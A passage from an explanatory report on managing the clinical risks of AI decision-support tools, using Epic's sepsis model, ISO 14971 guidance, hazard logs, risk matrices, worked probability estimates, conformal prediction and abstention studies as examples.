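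The hazards in Hagiwara and colleagues' list include over-reliance, undue distrust of the AI, and inconsistent or unclear explanations. The list has no separate entry for explanations that are clear and consistent but wrong. One safety constraint requires the clinician's understanding to align with the system's outputs. This presumably means that clinicians should understand what the outputs mean, but a doctor who believes a false alarm would also satisfy the literal wording.

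### The 2021 test of the Epic Sepsis Model

The loop between tests and scores is a simplified version of a problem that researchers suspected in Epic's first model. In June 2021, a University of Michigan team published an independent evaluation of the model. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) describes it as a retrospective study of 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The team defined sepsis much as American health agencies do and disregarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

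Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the model missed 67% of these cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. Since it issued alerts for nearly 7,000 patients, it caught roughly 840 cases, missed about 1,700 and raised some 6,000 false alarms.

The study also measured the model's AUROC, the probability that it gives a patient with the disease a higher score than a patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

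Epic and the study's researchers measured different things. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted the cases hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. A hospital buys an alert to catch cases its doctors have not yet recognised, which Epic's figure did not measure.

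Epic objected that the researchers had set the alert threshold too low, which produces more false alarms. A lower threshold does have that effect, but a higher one would have missed even more than 67% of the cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients that associated its system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. That study compared patients before and after staff began to receive alerts, so other changes at the hospital could account for some of the difference.

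### Causes that come with machine learning

A model may learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but won't help with the next patient. Researchers at Michigan later looked for one in the Epic model, using the scores of about 77,000 hospital patients. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone ordered a blood culture.

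The researchers suspected that some of the data reflected clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. Part of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because early sepsis produces fewer signs for any model to find. But a model is of little use to doctors if it does little better than chance before they act.

A faithful explanation could have helped or hurt here. If the alert had listed "antibiotics ordered" among its reasons, a careful safety officer might have spotted the shortcut. But a tired doctor might have taken it as support for his diagnosis, when the alert only reflected his own suspicion.

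Models that read scans can also learn shortcuts, like the one that responded to a head clamp instead of the bleed. If a hospital uses a portable scanner for patients who are too ill to be moved, a model trained there could learn to associate that scanner's image quality with bleeding and miss bleeds on scans from the main department.

When a disease has no agreed test, a model's measured performance can depend on which definition developers use for the labels, the answers a model learns from. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing clinicians the scores. They compared three accepted definitions of sepsis across 198,494 hospital visits. The definitions counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. The model's AUROC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively, and a manufacturer could honestly quote any of these figures.

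The sepsis definition with the most cases includes only patients for whom a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated therefore counts as not having sepsis, in both the training and test data. These are the patients an alert most needs to find, and the usual accuracy figures don't measure whether it finds them.

Training data may also be unrepresentative of the patients the tool will serve. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists one study of the first Epic model at nine hospitals, where AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse performance at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, where a working alert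 could do the most good.

Performance can also differ between groups of patients within one hospital. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care for predictions about the next eight hours. Wong and colleagues compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond what the groups' sepsis rates would explain. However, if doctors test one group less often than they should, the labels undercount sepsis in that group, and an audit that uses those labels cannot detect the problem.

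Finally, after release, a hospital may buy new monitors, the manufacturer may retrain the model, and the alert itself can change what staff do. Wong and colleagues point out that doctors who see more alerts may order more cultures and antibiotics, which makes more patients meet the definition of sepsis and so makes the alerts look more accurate. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived. Dutta and colleagues saw no drift either, but they monitored for less than six months.

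### What later versions fixed

Epic released the second version in 2022. Hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients, which partly addresses the problem of unrepresentative data. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits and found that it beat the first version at all four health systems, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, its AUROCs were still 0.80 to 0.90. The second version therefore seems to rely much less on the shortcut. At Mass General Brigham, however, its AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 for predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

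False alarms remain a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the second version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold, it would miss many more cases, even though the software would be working normally.

Patel and colleagues pooled the published tests of Epic's sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. That is a fair criticism of using the figure to judge the current product. But more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, so the older results still apply to some patients' care.

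### International guidance and its exclusion of language models

Manufacturers have had an international reference for hazards of this kind since June 2026, when ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, its guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) describes it as building on AAMI TIR 34971, a 2023 report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation. The British Standards Institution (BSI) had published the AAMI guidance in Britain as BS/AAMI 34971.

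The new document adds no requirements to ISO 14971. Its most practical part is a 15-row table that links hazards to foreseeable events, harms and possible controls. Its subjects include biased data, overfitting (learning quirks of the training cases that do not hold for new patients) and users' excessive trust. NSF mainly complains that the guidance rarely explains how to measure anything. For example, it tells manufacturers to consider whether the data represent the target patients, but not how many patients that takes.

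In the final draft, ISO named explainability as one of three ways AI devices differ from traditional ones, along with training and autonomy. It warned that even well-trained clinicians may struggle to understand the rationale behind an output. A risk analysis must therefore examine how difficult the model is to understand.

BSI confirms that the published document does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. ISO 14971 still applies to them, so their manufacturers must still look for hazards, but with less guidance. The excluded devices include software that drafts consultation notes and may leave out an allergy, chatbots that give different answers to the same question, and assistants that invent findings. They also include tools that go from summarising a record to suggesting a diagnosis, a boundary the MHRA workshop identified as difficult.

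NSF calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky", because language models are machine-learning models and many products combine them with other types. One of its examples is a generative program that removes noise from medical images. Suppose a hospital runs such a program on head scans before the bleed detector analyses them. If the program smooths away a three-millimetre bleed, the detector will correctly report no bleed in the image it receives. A manufacturer that analysed only the detector would have followed the guidance but missed this hazard.

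### A sample hazard log

Suppose a hospital is about to install a sepsis alert and its clinical safety officer has gone through the steps above. "AI error" would be a useless entry under cause, because nobody could do anything about it. Each cause has to be specific enough that somebody can check for it. The officer also records the safeguards the hospital already has, whether or not anyone has shown that they work. An extract from the log might read:

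| Cause | Hazardous situation | Harm | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model relies on signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis | A patient with an early infection has a low score, and the nurse postpones a check | Late antibiotics, organ failure or death | Nurses measure vital signs every four hours whatever the score |
| No blood count is available in the first hour | Emergency staff take the absence of an alert to mean low risk | Late treatment of a patient who arrived with sepsis | The triage nurse asks every patient about signs of infection |
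| Most alerts are false | A doctor dismisses a correct alert out of habit | Late treatment, organ failure or death | The software silences repeat alerts for eight hours |
| The explanation lists a fast pulse and low blood pressure, which fit sepsis but also fit internal bleeding | A doctor treats a patient for sepsis while she bleeds after surgery | Shock from blood loss, or death | A surgeon examines patients with an alert after an operation |

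A safety officer is most likely to leave out the entry for the misleading explanation, because nothing in the explanation is false. The patient's pulse is fast, her blood pressure is low, and both raised her score. The doctor's mistake is treating the list as evidence for sepsis in particular. The surgeon's examination protects the patient only if the surgeon considers bleeding before reading the same list.

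## Estimating the risk and judging whether it is acceptable

A hazard log lists what could go wrong with a sepsis alert. The team still has to estimate how badly and how often each hazard could hurt patients, and then decide whether the hospital can accept that risk.

### Scoring severity and probability

ISO 14971 lets manufacturers choose their own scales for severity and probability. ISO/TR 24971, ISO's general guidance on the standard, gives an example of each. Its severity scale has five levels: negligible (brief discomfort), minor (a temporary injury that needs no treatment), serious (an injury that needs treatment), critical (permanent impairment) and catastrophic (death). Its probability scale also has five, from "improbable" (below one in a million) to "frequent" (one in a thousand or more). The three levels in between, "remote", "occasional" and "probable", each cover a tenfold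 range.

ISO recommends estimating risk numerically when there are enough data. Otherwise it prefers the judgement of qualified experts to a highly uncertain numerical estimate.

Harm usually results from several steps, so the guidance suggests splitting its probability into two factors. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that this situation then leads to harm. Multiplying them gives the probability of harm.

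ISO's example is a wire inside a medical device. The insulation cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off (0.1), and the user connects and turns on the device (0.1) and then removes the cover (0.1). P1 is the product of these four numbers, or 1 in 100,000. A user within reach of the live wire then has a 1 in 10 chance of an unpleasant shock, a 1 in 100 chance of a burn and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The overall probability of death is therefore 1 in 100 million. This one hazardous situation produces three risks, and ISO warns against looking only at the most severe or the most likely.

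The split is useful for decision support because the people who know how often the software is wrong seldom know what a doctor will do next. It is optional, though, and some practitioners dislike it. In *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), a discussion among regulatory specialists, O'Leary called it "pedagogical and not practical" and pointed out that the annex describing it creates no requirements.

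### Adding the clinician to the calculation

For decision support, the chain needs a separate term for the clinician:

P(harm) = P(AI wrong) × P(clinician follows it, given that it is wrong) × P(harm, given the wrong action)

Laboratory testing offers a close precedent. ISO advises test makers to estimate how likely a clinician is to believe an incorrect result, how likely that belief is to lead to a wrong decision, and how likely the decision is to injure the patient. Clinicians tend to question a result that contradicts the patient's condition and to accept a plausible one. In ISO's laboratory example, the hazardous situation begins when the clinician receives the wrong result. If a team treats decision support the same way, the first term of the chain is P1 and the other two make up P2.

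According to the guidance, ISO 14971's exclusion of clinical decisions covers a doctor's initial decision to use a device, but not decisions that a wrong result has influenced.

Explanations are meant to lower the middle term, which makes them an unusual kind of risk control. ISO tells test makers to concentrate on P1 because clinicians' decisions are largely beyond a manufacturer's control. A company that claims its explanation reduces risk is making a claim about how clinicians behave, so it needs evidence from clinicians.

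The evidence for the chain is also split between the manufacturer, which has the error rates, and the hospital, which can observe its own staff. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, explains that a manufacturer does not have to show a hospital its ISO 14971 file, but where DCB0129 applies it must hand over the clinical safety case report and say which risk controls it expects the hospital to carry out.

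The middle term has to describe how clinicians perform on the cases the software gets wrong, and their average performance can be a poor guide. The Geneva residents, working without the software's output, missed 11% of the bleeds that the software missed but only 2% of those it found. A team that used the residents' overall miss rate of just under 4% would have expected the software and the residents to miss two of the same bleeds, but the actual number was six. These are small counts from one hospital, but similar overlap is likely wherever the same cases are difficult for both the software and the clinician.

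### A worked example: a sepsis alert

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients a year and 500 of them develop sepsis. The alert flags 80% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and raises no alert for 85% of the patients without sepsis (its specificity). It therefore flags 400 cases, misses 100 and raises 1,425 false alarms, so about 22% of its alerts are correct.

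Without the alert, clinicians recognise 70% of sepsis cases in time. With it, they recognise 90% of the flagged cases but only 50% of the unflagged ones, because some clinicians are reassured when no alert appears.

| Sepsis cases | Recognised late without the alert | Recognised late with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 400 that the alert flags | 120 | 40 |
| 100 that the alert misses | 30 | 50 |
| All 500 | 150 | 90 |

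Late recognition falls from 150 cases to 90. The alert helps 80 patients and harms 20, but the hospital's annual figures will show only the net improvement of 60.

This estimate assumes that one in ten patients whose sepsis staff recognise late dies because of the delay. The alert misses sepsis in 1% of admissions, and in half of those cases staff accept the lack of an alert and recognise the sepsis late. The risk of death is therefore 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0005 per admission, or five deaths a year in 10,000 admissions. Three of the five would have happened anyway, because staff working alone would have recognised 30 of the 100 missed cases late. The 0.5 includes every case in which a clinician agrees with a wrong output, even if the clinician would have made the same mistake unaided.

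Suppose the alert comes with a list of the measurements that raised the score. The list might persuade doctors to act sooner on some of the 40 correct alerts that they respond to too late. It could also change how they respond to false alarms. If one false alarm in ten leads to antibiotics, about 140 patients a year get drugs they do not need. That number would fall by about 70 if the list halved the rate, but rise by about 140 if the list doubled it by making false alarms more convincing.

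An explanation that appears only with alerts cannot help the 20 patients whose sepsis staff overlook because there was no alert, and it might even increase that number. If a good explanation makes staff trust the whole system more, they may recognise 95% of flagged cases in time but only 40% of unflagged ones. Late cases would fall again, from 90 to 80, but those caused by relying on the absence of an alert would rise from 20 to 30. A study that tested the explanation only on flagged patients would show a benefit and would not detect these 10 additional cases.

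The figure of 20 is based on the assumption that staff working alone would recognise 70% of the cases the alert misses, the same share as for the other cases. The overlap in Geneva is a reason to doubt this. If staff would recognise only 50% of the missed cases and 75% of the others, the hospital would still have 150 late cases without the alert, but the alert would not cause any new ones. A hospital can check this during a silent run by counting how many of the missed cases staff recognise in time.

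### From an estimate to a rating

Under DCB0160, the hospital has to give each hazard a risk rating. TEWV's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023), written for a mental health trust in northern England, uses this five-by-five matrix:

| Severity | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
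| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The severity levels depend partly on how many patients are affected. One death is classed as major, and several deaths as catastrophic. A risk rating of 1 is acceptable, and a 2 is acceptable if the cost of reducing the risk further would outweigh the benefit. A 3 is undesirable, and is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. Ratings of 4 and 5 are unacceptable.

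The trust defines likelihood in words, which makes the sepsis alert's risk hard to rate. The chance of a death after a missed case is 5 in 10,000 per admission. That could be "low" ("in the great majority of occasions will not" occur) or "very low" (a "nearly negligible possibility"), for a rating of 3 or 2. But five such deaths are expected over a year, so at least one is almost certain, which makes the likelihood "very high" and the rating 5. Two careful safety officers could therefore put the same hazard at opposite ends of the scale. On ISO's example scale, 5 in 10,000 is "probable", the second-highest level.

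The remedy is to state the unit, such as per admission or per year, and give each word a numerical range. ISO recommends ranges that do not overlap.

Hospitals may also use a different matrix for their general risk register. Business Services Organisation (2026) in Northern Ireland and RDaSH's *APPENDIX 10 Risk Matrix* (2023), from an English trust, both multiply a severity score by a likelihood score, each from 1 to 5. On the resulting scale of 1 to 25, a score of 4 is a moderate risk, whereas a 4 on TEWV's clinical safety matrix is unacceptable. Copying a score from the clinical safety register to the general one without its scale can therefore make an unacceptable risk look moderate.

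### What risk matrices get wrong

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that little research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices improve decisions. The matrices have nonetheless remained popular. According to *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, the World Health Organization has adopted them for acute public health events and drinking water.

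The categories are coarse. On ISO's example scale, hazards that kill one patient in 1,100 and one in 9,000 are both "probable", so they fall in the same cell. Matrices can also treat very different risks as equal. In the Northern Irish scheme, a rare catastrophe and an almost certain but negligible harm both score 5. TEWV's matrix avoids multiplication but also gives its two opposite corners a rating of 3.

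A risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a hospital scores severity and probability using ISO's example levels, then multiplies the two scores. If missed sepsis kills 9 patients in 100,000, it scores 5 for severity and 3 for probability, giving 15. If unnecessary antibiotics permanently damage the hearing of 11 patients in 100,000, that harm scores 4 for each, giving 16. The hearing loss ranks higher than the deaths because the boundary between probability levels 3 and 4 falls between 9 and 11 patients in 100,000. The scores only put the levels in order, so multiplying them assumes distances between levels that nobody has measured.

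The probabilities themselves may be guesses. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people favour matrices when they have little or no data. According to Pickering's *Risk matrices*, one common use of a matrix is to reassess a risk to show that a control has worked. This use can do the most damage to the case for an explanation. Suppose a team adds an explanation to its alert and changes the likelihood of a patient's death from "high" to "medium". The rating drops from 4 to 3, so a risk that was unacceptable may now count as acceptable, although nobody has watched a doctor use the explanation.

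Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends matrices as a way to keep a workshop on track, get people talking and focus managers on the highest priorities. He thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He accepts much of the criticism, but argues that studying a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs reveals little about how it performs in real use. This is a fair defence of using a matrix to aid discussion. For example, a nurse and an engineer who disagree about whether a missed alert is "low" or "medium" may discover that they have different wards in mind. But Talbot's defence does not justify using a lower score as evidence that an explanation works. To support that claim, the log should include the estimate behind the rating and its source.

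### Recording uncertainty about a rare failure

Some probabilities are too uncertain for a matrix to handle well. BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software*, written for the 2007 edition of the standard, notes that software does not wear out and fail at random. It advises looking for possible faults instead of estimating their probability, and in most cases rating them on severity alone.

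This suits a programming fault that shows one patient's score in another patient's record. It suits the ordinary errors of a learned model less well, because a team can count them on test patients, as with the 20% of sepsis cases that the example alert misses. The log should record the two kinds of error separately.

For a rare fault, ISO suggests giving a broad range for its probability or stating that the probability is no worse than some value. If a fault affects each patient with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

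Suppose the team checks 3,000 admissions and finds no scores in the wrong record. This shows, with 95% confidence, only that the probability of a mix-up is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. The fault could still be "probable" on ISO's scale, so the result does not justify writing "very low" in the log. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 admissions without a fault. The calculation also assumes that the checkers would have noticed a mix-up and that the software did not change during the checks.

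An entry might read: "We checked 3,000 admissions by hand and found no scores assigned to the wrong patient. The probability of this error is no worse than 1 in 1,000 (95% confidence). We rated the risk on its severity, which is major. We will repeat the check after any change to the link with the patient record." A later safety officer can then see what the team knew and when the figure stops being valid.

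If one term in a chain is unknown, ISO allows the team to set it to 1. For the clinician's term, this means assuming that staff never catch a case the alert misses, so the estimate includes no benefit from an untested explanation. In the sepsis example, deaths after missed cases would double from five to ten a year. Late cases would rise to 140, still slightly below the 150 without the alert, but 70 of them would be new. ISO considers this approach useful when it shows that a risk is clearly negligible or clearly too high. It shows neither here, so the hospital has to measure how often its staff catch the cases the alert misses.

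### Deciding whether the benefit justifies the harm

ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer's top management to set a policy on how much risk is acceptable, but does not set a level itself. The criteria based on that policy go into the risk management plan. Writing them down before the results arrive makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results. TEWV accepts low and moderate residual risks. It accepts significant risks if there is evidence that they are as low as reasonably practicable and, exceptionally, high or very high risks if a clinical risk-benefit analysis justifies them.

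Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer may weigh benefits against an unacceptable risk only after finding that it cannot practicably reduce the risk any further. Commercial advantages do not count as benefits. In the sepsis example, late cases would fall from 90 to 70 if staff checked unflagged patients as carefully as they did before the alert was introduced. The hospital should therefore look for a way to restore that level of checking before it argues that the benefit to 80 patients outweighs the harm to 20.

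Suppose the 20 late cases remain despite attempts to prevent them. The alert then helps patients with the kind of sepsis the model recognises, but harms other patients, who have a kind it misses and whose doctors would have caught it without the alert. In favour of the alert, nobody knows on admission which group a patient will belong to, and the alert lowers the chance that a patient's sepsis is recognised late from 30% to 18%. Rejecting the alert would also harm people, because 80 patients a year who could have been treated on time would be treated late.

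That argument fails if the hospital can tell in advance which patients will be worse off. Suppose 100 of the 500 sepsis patients take drugs that suppress the immune system, so they often have no fever, and the alert flags only 40 of them. Suppose also that staff respond at the same rates as before, both when the alert fires and when it doesn't.

| Patients with sepsis | Flagged | Late without the alert | Late with the alert |
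|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on immune-suppressing drugs | 40 | 30 | 34 |
| 400 others | 360 | 120 | 56 |
| All 500 | 400 | 150 | 90 |

The totals are the same as in the first table, but the alert makes care worse for patients who were already vulnerable. At these recognition rates, an alert helps a group only if it flags more than half of the group's sepsis cases. The Michigan team found that the first Epic model missed two-thirds of all cases, and an alert with that miss rate would leave patients worse off overall. A hospital should do this calculation for each group it has reason to worry about, even when the overall figure looks good.

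False alarms also cause problems. Some of the 1,425 patients will have blood tests or antibiotics they do not need, and nurses will have less time for other patients. Shahidipour notes that the English standards consider only risks to patients, whereas ISO 14971 also covers users. A nurse's exhaustion therefore belongs in the DCB0160 hazard log only because it could harm patients.

A hazard log records the harm a tool could do but usually leaves out the harm that happens without it, so the comparison with current care is easily lost. An entry for 50 late cases after a silent alert looks alarming if the log omits that the hospital had 150 late cases before it had the tool. Some NHS guidance includes the comparison. The *Core Information Standard*, for shared care records, recommends reducing risk scores to 2, "or better than human transcription alone".

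The alert can also be compared with alternatives other than current care. ISO asks whether another solution could achieve the same benefit with less risk. If more frequent checks by nurses would also reduce late cases to 90, without leading anyone to rely on the absence of an alert, the alert's improvement over current care would be a weak reason to buy it.

Finally, someone has to judge all the remaining risks together. ISO recommends this because many risks just below the limit can be unacceptable in combination. It warns that adding up the individual scores will not work, because the harms differ in kind and some probabilities are much less certain than others. At TEWV, the clinical safety officer makes a recommendation and top management is accountable for the decision. The trust does not give its safety officers delivery targets that could conflict with their advice, so the person who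 recommends for or against switching on the alert is not also responsible for launching it on time.

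## Choosing risk controls, and where explanation ranks among them

Each year in the sepsis example, staff recognise 20 cases too late because the absence of an alert reassured them. The hospital could reduce this number in several ways, and ISO 14971 ranks them.

### The order of preference

BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* describes three steps:

1. The manufacturer first tries to make the design inherently safe, so that the hazardous situation cannot occur. One example is an electrical device whose live parts nobody can touch.
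2. If that is impossible, it adds protective measures, such as covers or alarms, which lower the probability or severity of harm.
3. If the risk is still too high, it gives users information for safety, such as warnings, instructions and training.

A safe design protects every patient, whereas a warning works only if someone reads it, believes it and has time to act.

A control for the same risk can often take any of the three forms. Suppose a cancer treatment recommender could suggest a fatal dose. The developer can build the software so that it cannot recommend more than the safe maximum dose, which is a design measure. The hospital's prescribing system can block a high dose until a pharmacist approves it, which is a protective measure. Or the screen can show a warning beside the dose, which counts as information, the weakest kind of control. The boundary between the last two is not sharp.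 Johner Institute, a consultancy, classes a pop-up about two drugs that reinforce each other as information, while BSI counts alarms as protective measures.

### Where an explanation belongs

ISO says in the 2025 draft of its machine-learning guidance that manufacturers can include elements of explainability in the information for safety. A list of reasons on a screen belongs there, because it can reduce risk only if a clinician reads it and acts.

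The same draft lists human oversight "with intervention mechanisms" among the protective measures. The patient is protected by the clinician's power to intervene, such as a hold that keeps him in hospital until a radiologist has read the scan. An explanation only informs the person who might use that power, so supporting oversight is not enough to earn it the higher rank. Even oversight seems to be ranked too high, since it fails in the same way as a warning if the person overseeing the software notices nothing.

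Developers can also use explanations before release. If they see that a readable model raises the score once a doctor has ordered antibiotics, they can remove that input and retest the model. This is a design measure, so it protects patients even if no one on the ward reads an explanation.

Some models are too opaque to explain fully. For these, according to MHRA, the AAMI/BSI guide calls for a justification and appropriate mitigations. Where full explanation is possible, the guide calls for explanations that include the weight of each feature, such as blood pressure. ISO's draft of the successor document keeps this approach, calling for a "full justification" and appropriate risk controls. Neither requirement is strict. BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) states that nobody should quote the guide as if it were a specification.

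Developers could reasonably justify an opaque scan reader by showing that they had tried an interpretable model and that it missed more bleeds. They should then compensate for the missing explanation with controls from higher in the order of risk controls. A longer user manual would be a poor substitute because, like an explanation, it depends on someone reading it.

### Controls aimed at particular failures

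Most of the alternatives to an explanation deal with one kind of failure and leave others alone:

| Control | Failure it addresses | Example | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower intended use | The patient belongs to a group the model handles badly | The software gives no score to anyone under 18 | Errors on eligible patients |
| Input quality checks | Data are missing, late or impossible | The software rejects a pulse of 720 | A believable pulse from the wrong patient |
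| Detection of unfamiliar cases | The case is unlike the training data | The software flags scans from a new type of scanner | A thin bleed on an ordinary scan |
| Calibrated probabilities | Staff misread the score | A score of 30% means that about 30% of such patients have sepsis | Patients with sepsis and a low score |
| Abstention | The software presents a guess as a finding | The software withholds uncertain results | Confident errors |
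| Second reader | The first reader and the software make the same mistake | A senior radiologist reads the scan before discharge | Bleeds that all of them miss |
| Limits on doses or actions | A wrong recommendation becomes an order | The prescribing system blocks an excessive dose | A wrong drug at a normal dose |

Narrowing the intended use counts as a design measure only if the software enforces the restriction, and a restriction that appears only in the manual counts as information.

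To check calibration, a hospital can take 200 past patients with scores of about 30% and count how many had sepsis. The count should be close to 60. The result may not hold at a hospital where sepsis is half as common. A well-calibrated model can still be useless. If 5% of patients have sepsis, a model that gives everyone a score of 5% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help clinicians tell which patients are at higher risk.

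Second readers are expensive, so hospitals would like to use them only where they are most likely to find an error. They could call one in when the clinician's diagnosis differs from the software's. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* compared the diagnoses of medical experts with those of a language model, ConfiDx, on 200 cases. The experts' first diagnosis was wrong in 38 of them. Using a second reader whenever the model's diagnosis differed would have meant 42 extra readings, covering 28 of the 38 wrong diagnoses and 14 of the 162 correct ones.

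Experts who used ConfiDx got better at recognising uncertain cases, but their diagnoses did not become substantially more accurate. This is some reason to bring in another reader instead of asking the first to reconsider, although the study did not test a second reader.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a list of possible answers and guarantees how often the list will contain the right one. For example, if a model classifies each bright spot on a head scan as a bleed, calcium or an artefact (a flaw in the image), a hospital could ask for lists that contain the right answer at least 80% of the time.

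1. The hospital takes nine scans with known answers, none of which the developers used for training. A real project would use hundreds.
2. For each scan, it subtracts the probability that the model gave to the true answer from 1. A high result means that the model did badly. Sorted, the nine results are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85.
3. It adds one to the number of scans and multiplies by 0.8, rounding up if necessary. Here that gives 8, so the eighth result, 0.60, becomes the threshold.
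4. For each new scan, it lists every answer for which 1 minus the probability is 0.60 or less. In other words, it lists every answer with a probability of at least 0.40.

| New patient | Bleed | Calcium | Artefact | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Bleed |
| B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.05 | Bleed, calcium |
| C | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | Empty |

Without the list, a doctor might see only "calcium" for patient B. The empty list for patient C means no answer was likely enough, so the scan should go to a radiologist.

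The method works because a new scan that resembles the nine old ones is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has an 80% chance of falling in the first eight. This holds however poor the model is, but a poor model will produce long lists, and a list that includes every possible answer is useless even though it is always right.

The guarantee holds on average over many similar scans. It does not mean that patient A has an 80% chance of a bleed, or that the method works equally well for every condition. Suppose the hospital sets the target at 90% and applies the method to 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a bleed. The lists could contain the right answer for 855 of the 900 scans without a bleed but only 45 of the 100 with one. That makes 900 of 1,000, which meets the 90% target even though more than half of the bleeds are missing from their lists.

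The hospital can fix this by setting a separate threshold for each answer, but a 90% guarantee requires at least nine examples of each. The Geneva study included only eight chronic subdural bleeds. If a model treated these as a separate answer, step 3 would call for the ninth result when there are only eight, so the method would have to put "chronic subdural bleed" on every list.

The guarantee also fails if new scans stop resembling the old ones, for example because the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to admit older patients. Wrong reference diagnoses undermine it too. The guaranteed rate is an average over all lists, so lists with only one answer may be right less often. It therefore doesn't justify a doctor being less careful when she sees a single answer.

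### What clinicians do when the software abstains

A model that abstains is meant to withhold its output when it is likely to be wrong. The first difficulty is that it may abstain in the wrong cases. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reviews recent research and concludes that abstention has almost no relation to accuracy and that models rarely abstain where it matters clinically. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an accurate model will abstain when it should.

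The second difficulty is that developers usually evaluate abstention by simulation, assuming that a doctor who gets no prediction decides as she would have without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians read written cases of patients with respiratory failure and chose treatments for them. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none.

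Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's predictions. For the other 134, the software hid every wrong prediction and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". To imitate an imperfect system, it also hid a few correct predictions, about one in nine of those it withheld. The results for these difficult decisions were:

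| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions returned overtreatment to its level without AI, but undertreatment stayed as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. The clinicians seem to have read the message as a hint that the disease was absent, although each had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Undertreatment may also be the worse error in these patients.

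The increase in omitted treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support and 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group contained more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also have contributed. On the other hand, the software hid every wrong prediction, which no real system could do.

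The result matters for the sepsis alert because "no score available" could reassure a nurse just as a low score does. A safer design would have the abstention trigger an action, such as an automatic request for a doctor to examine the patient. The abstention would then be a protective measure that doesn't depend on how the nurse interprets a message.

### Learned deferral

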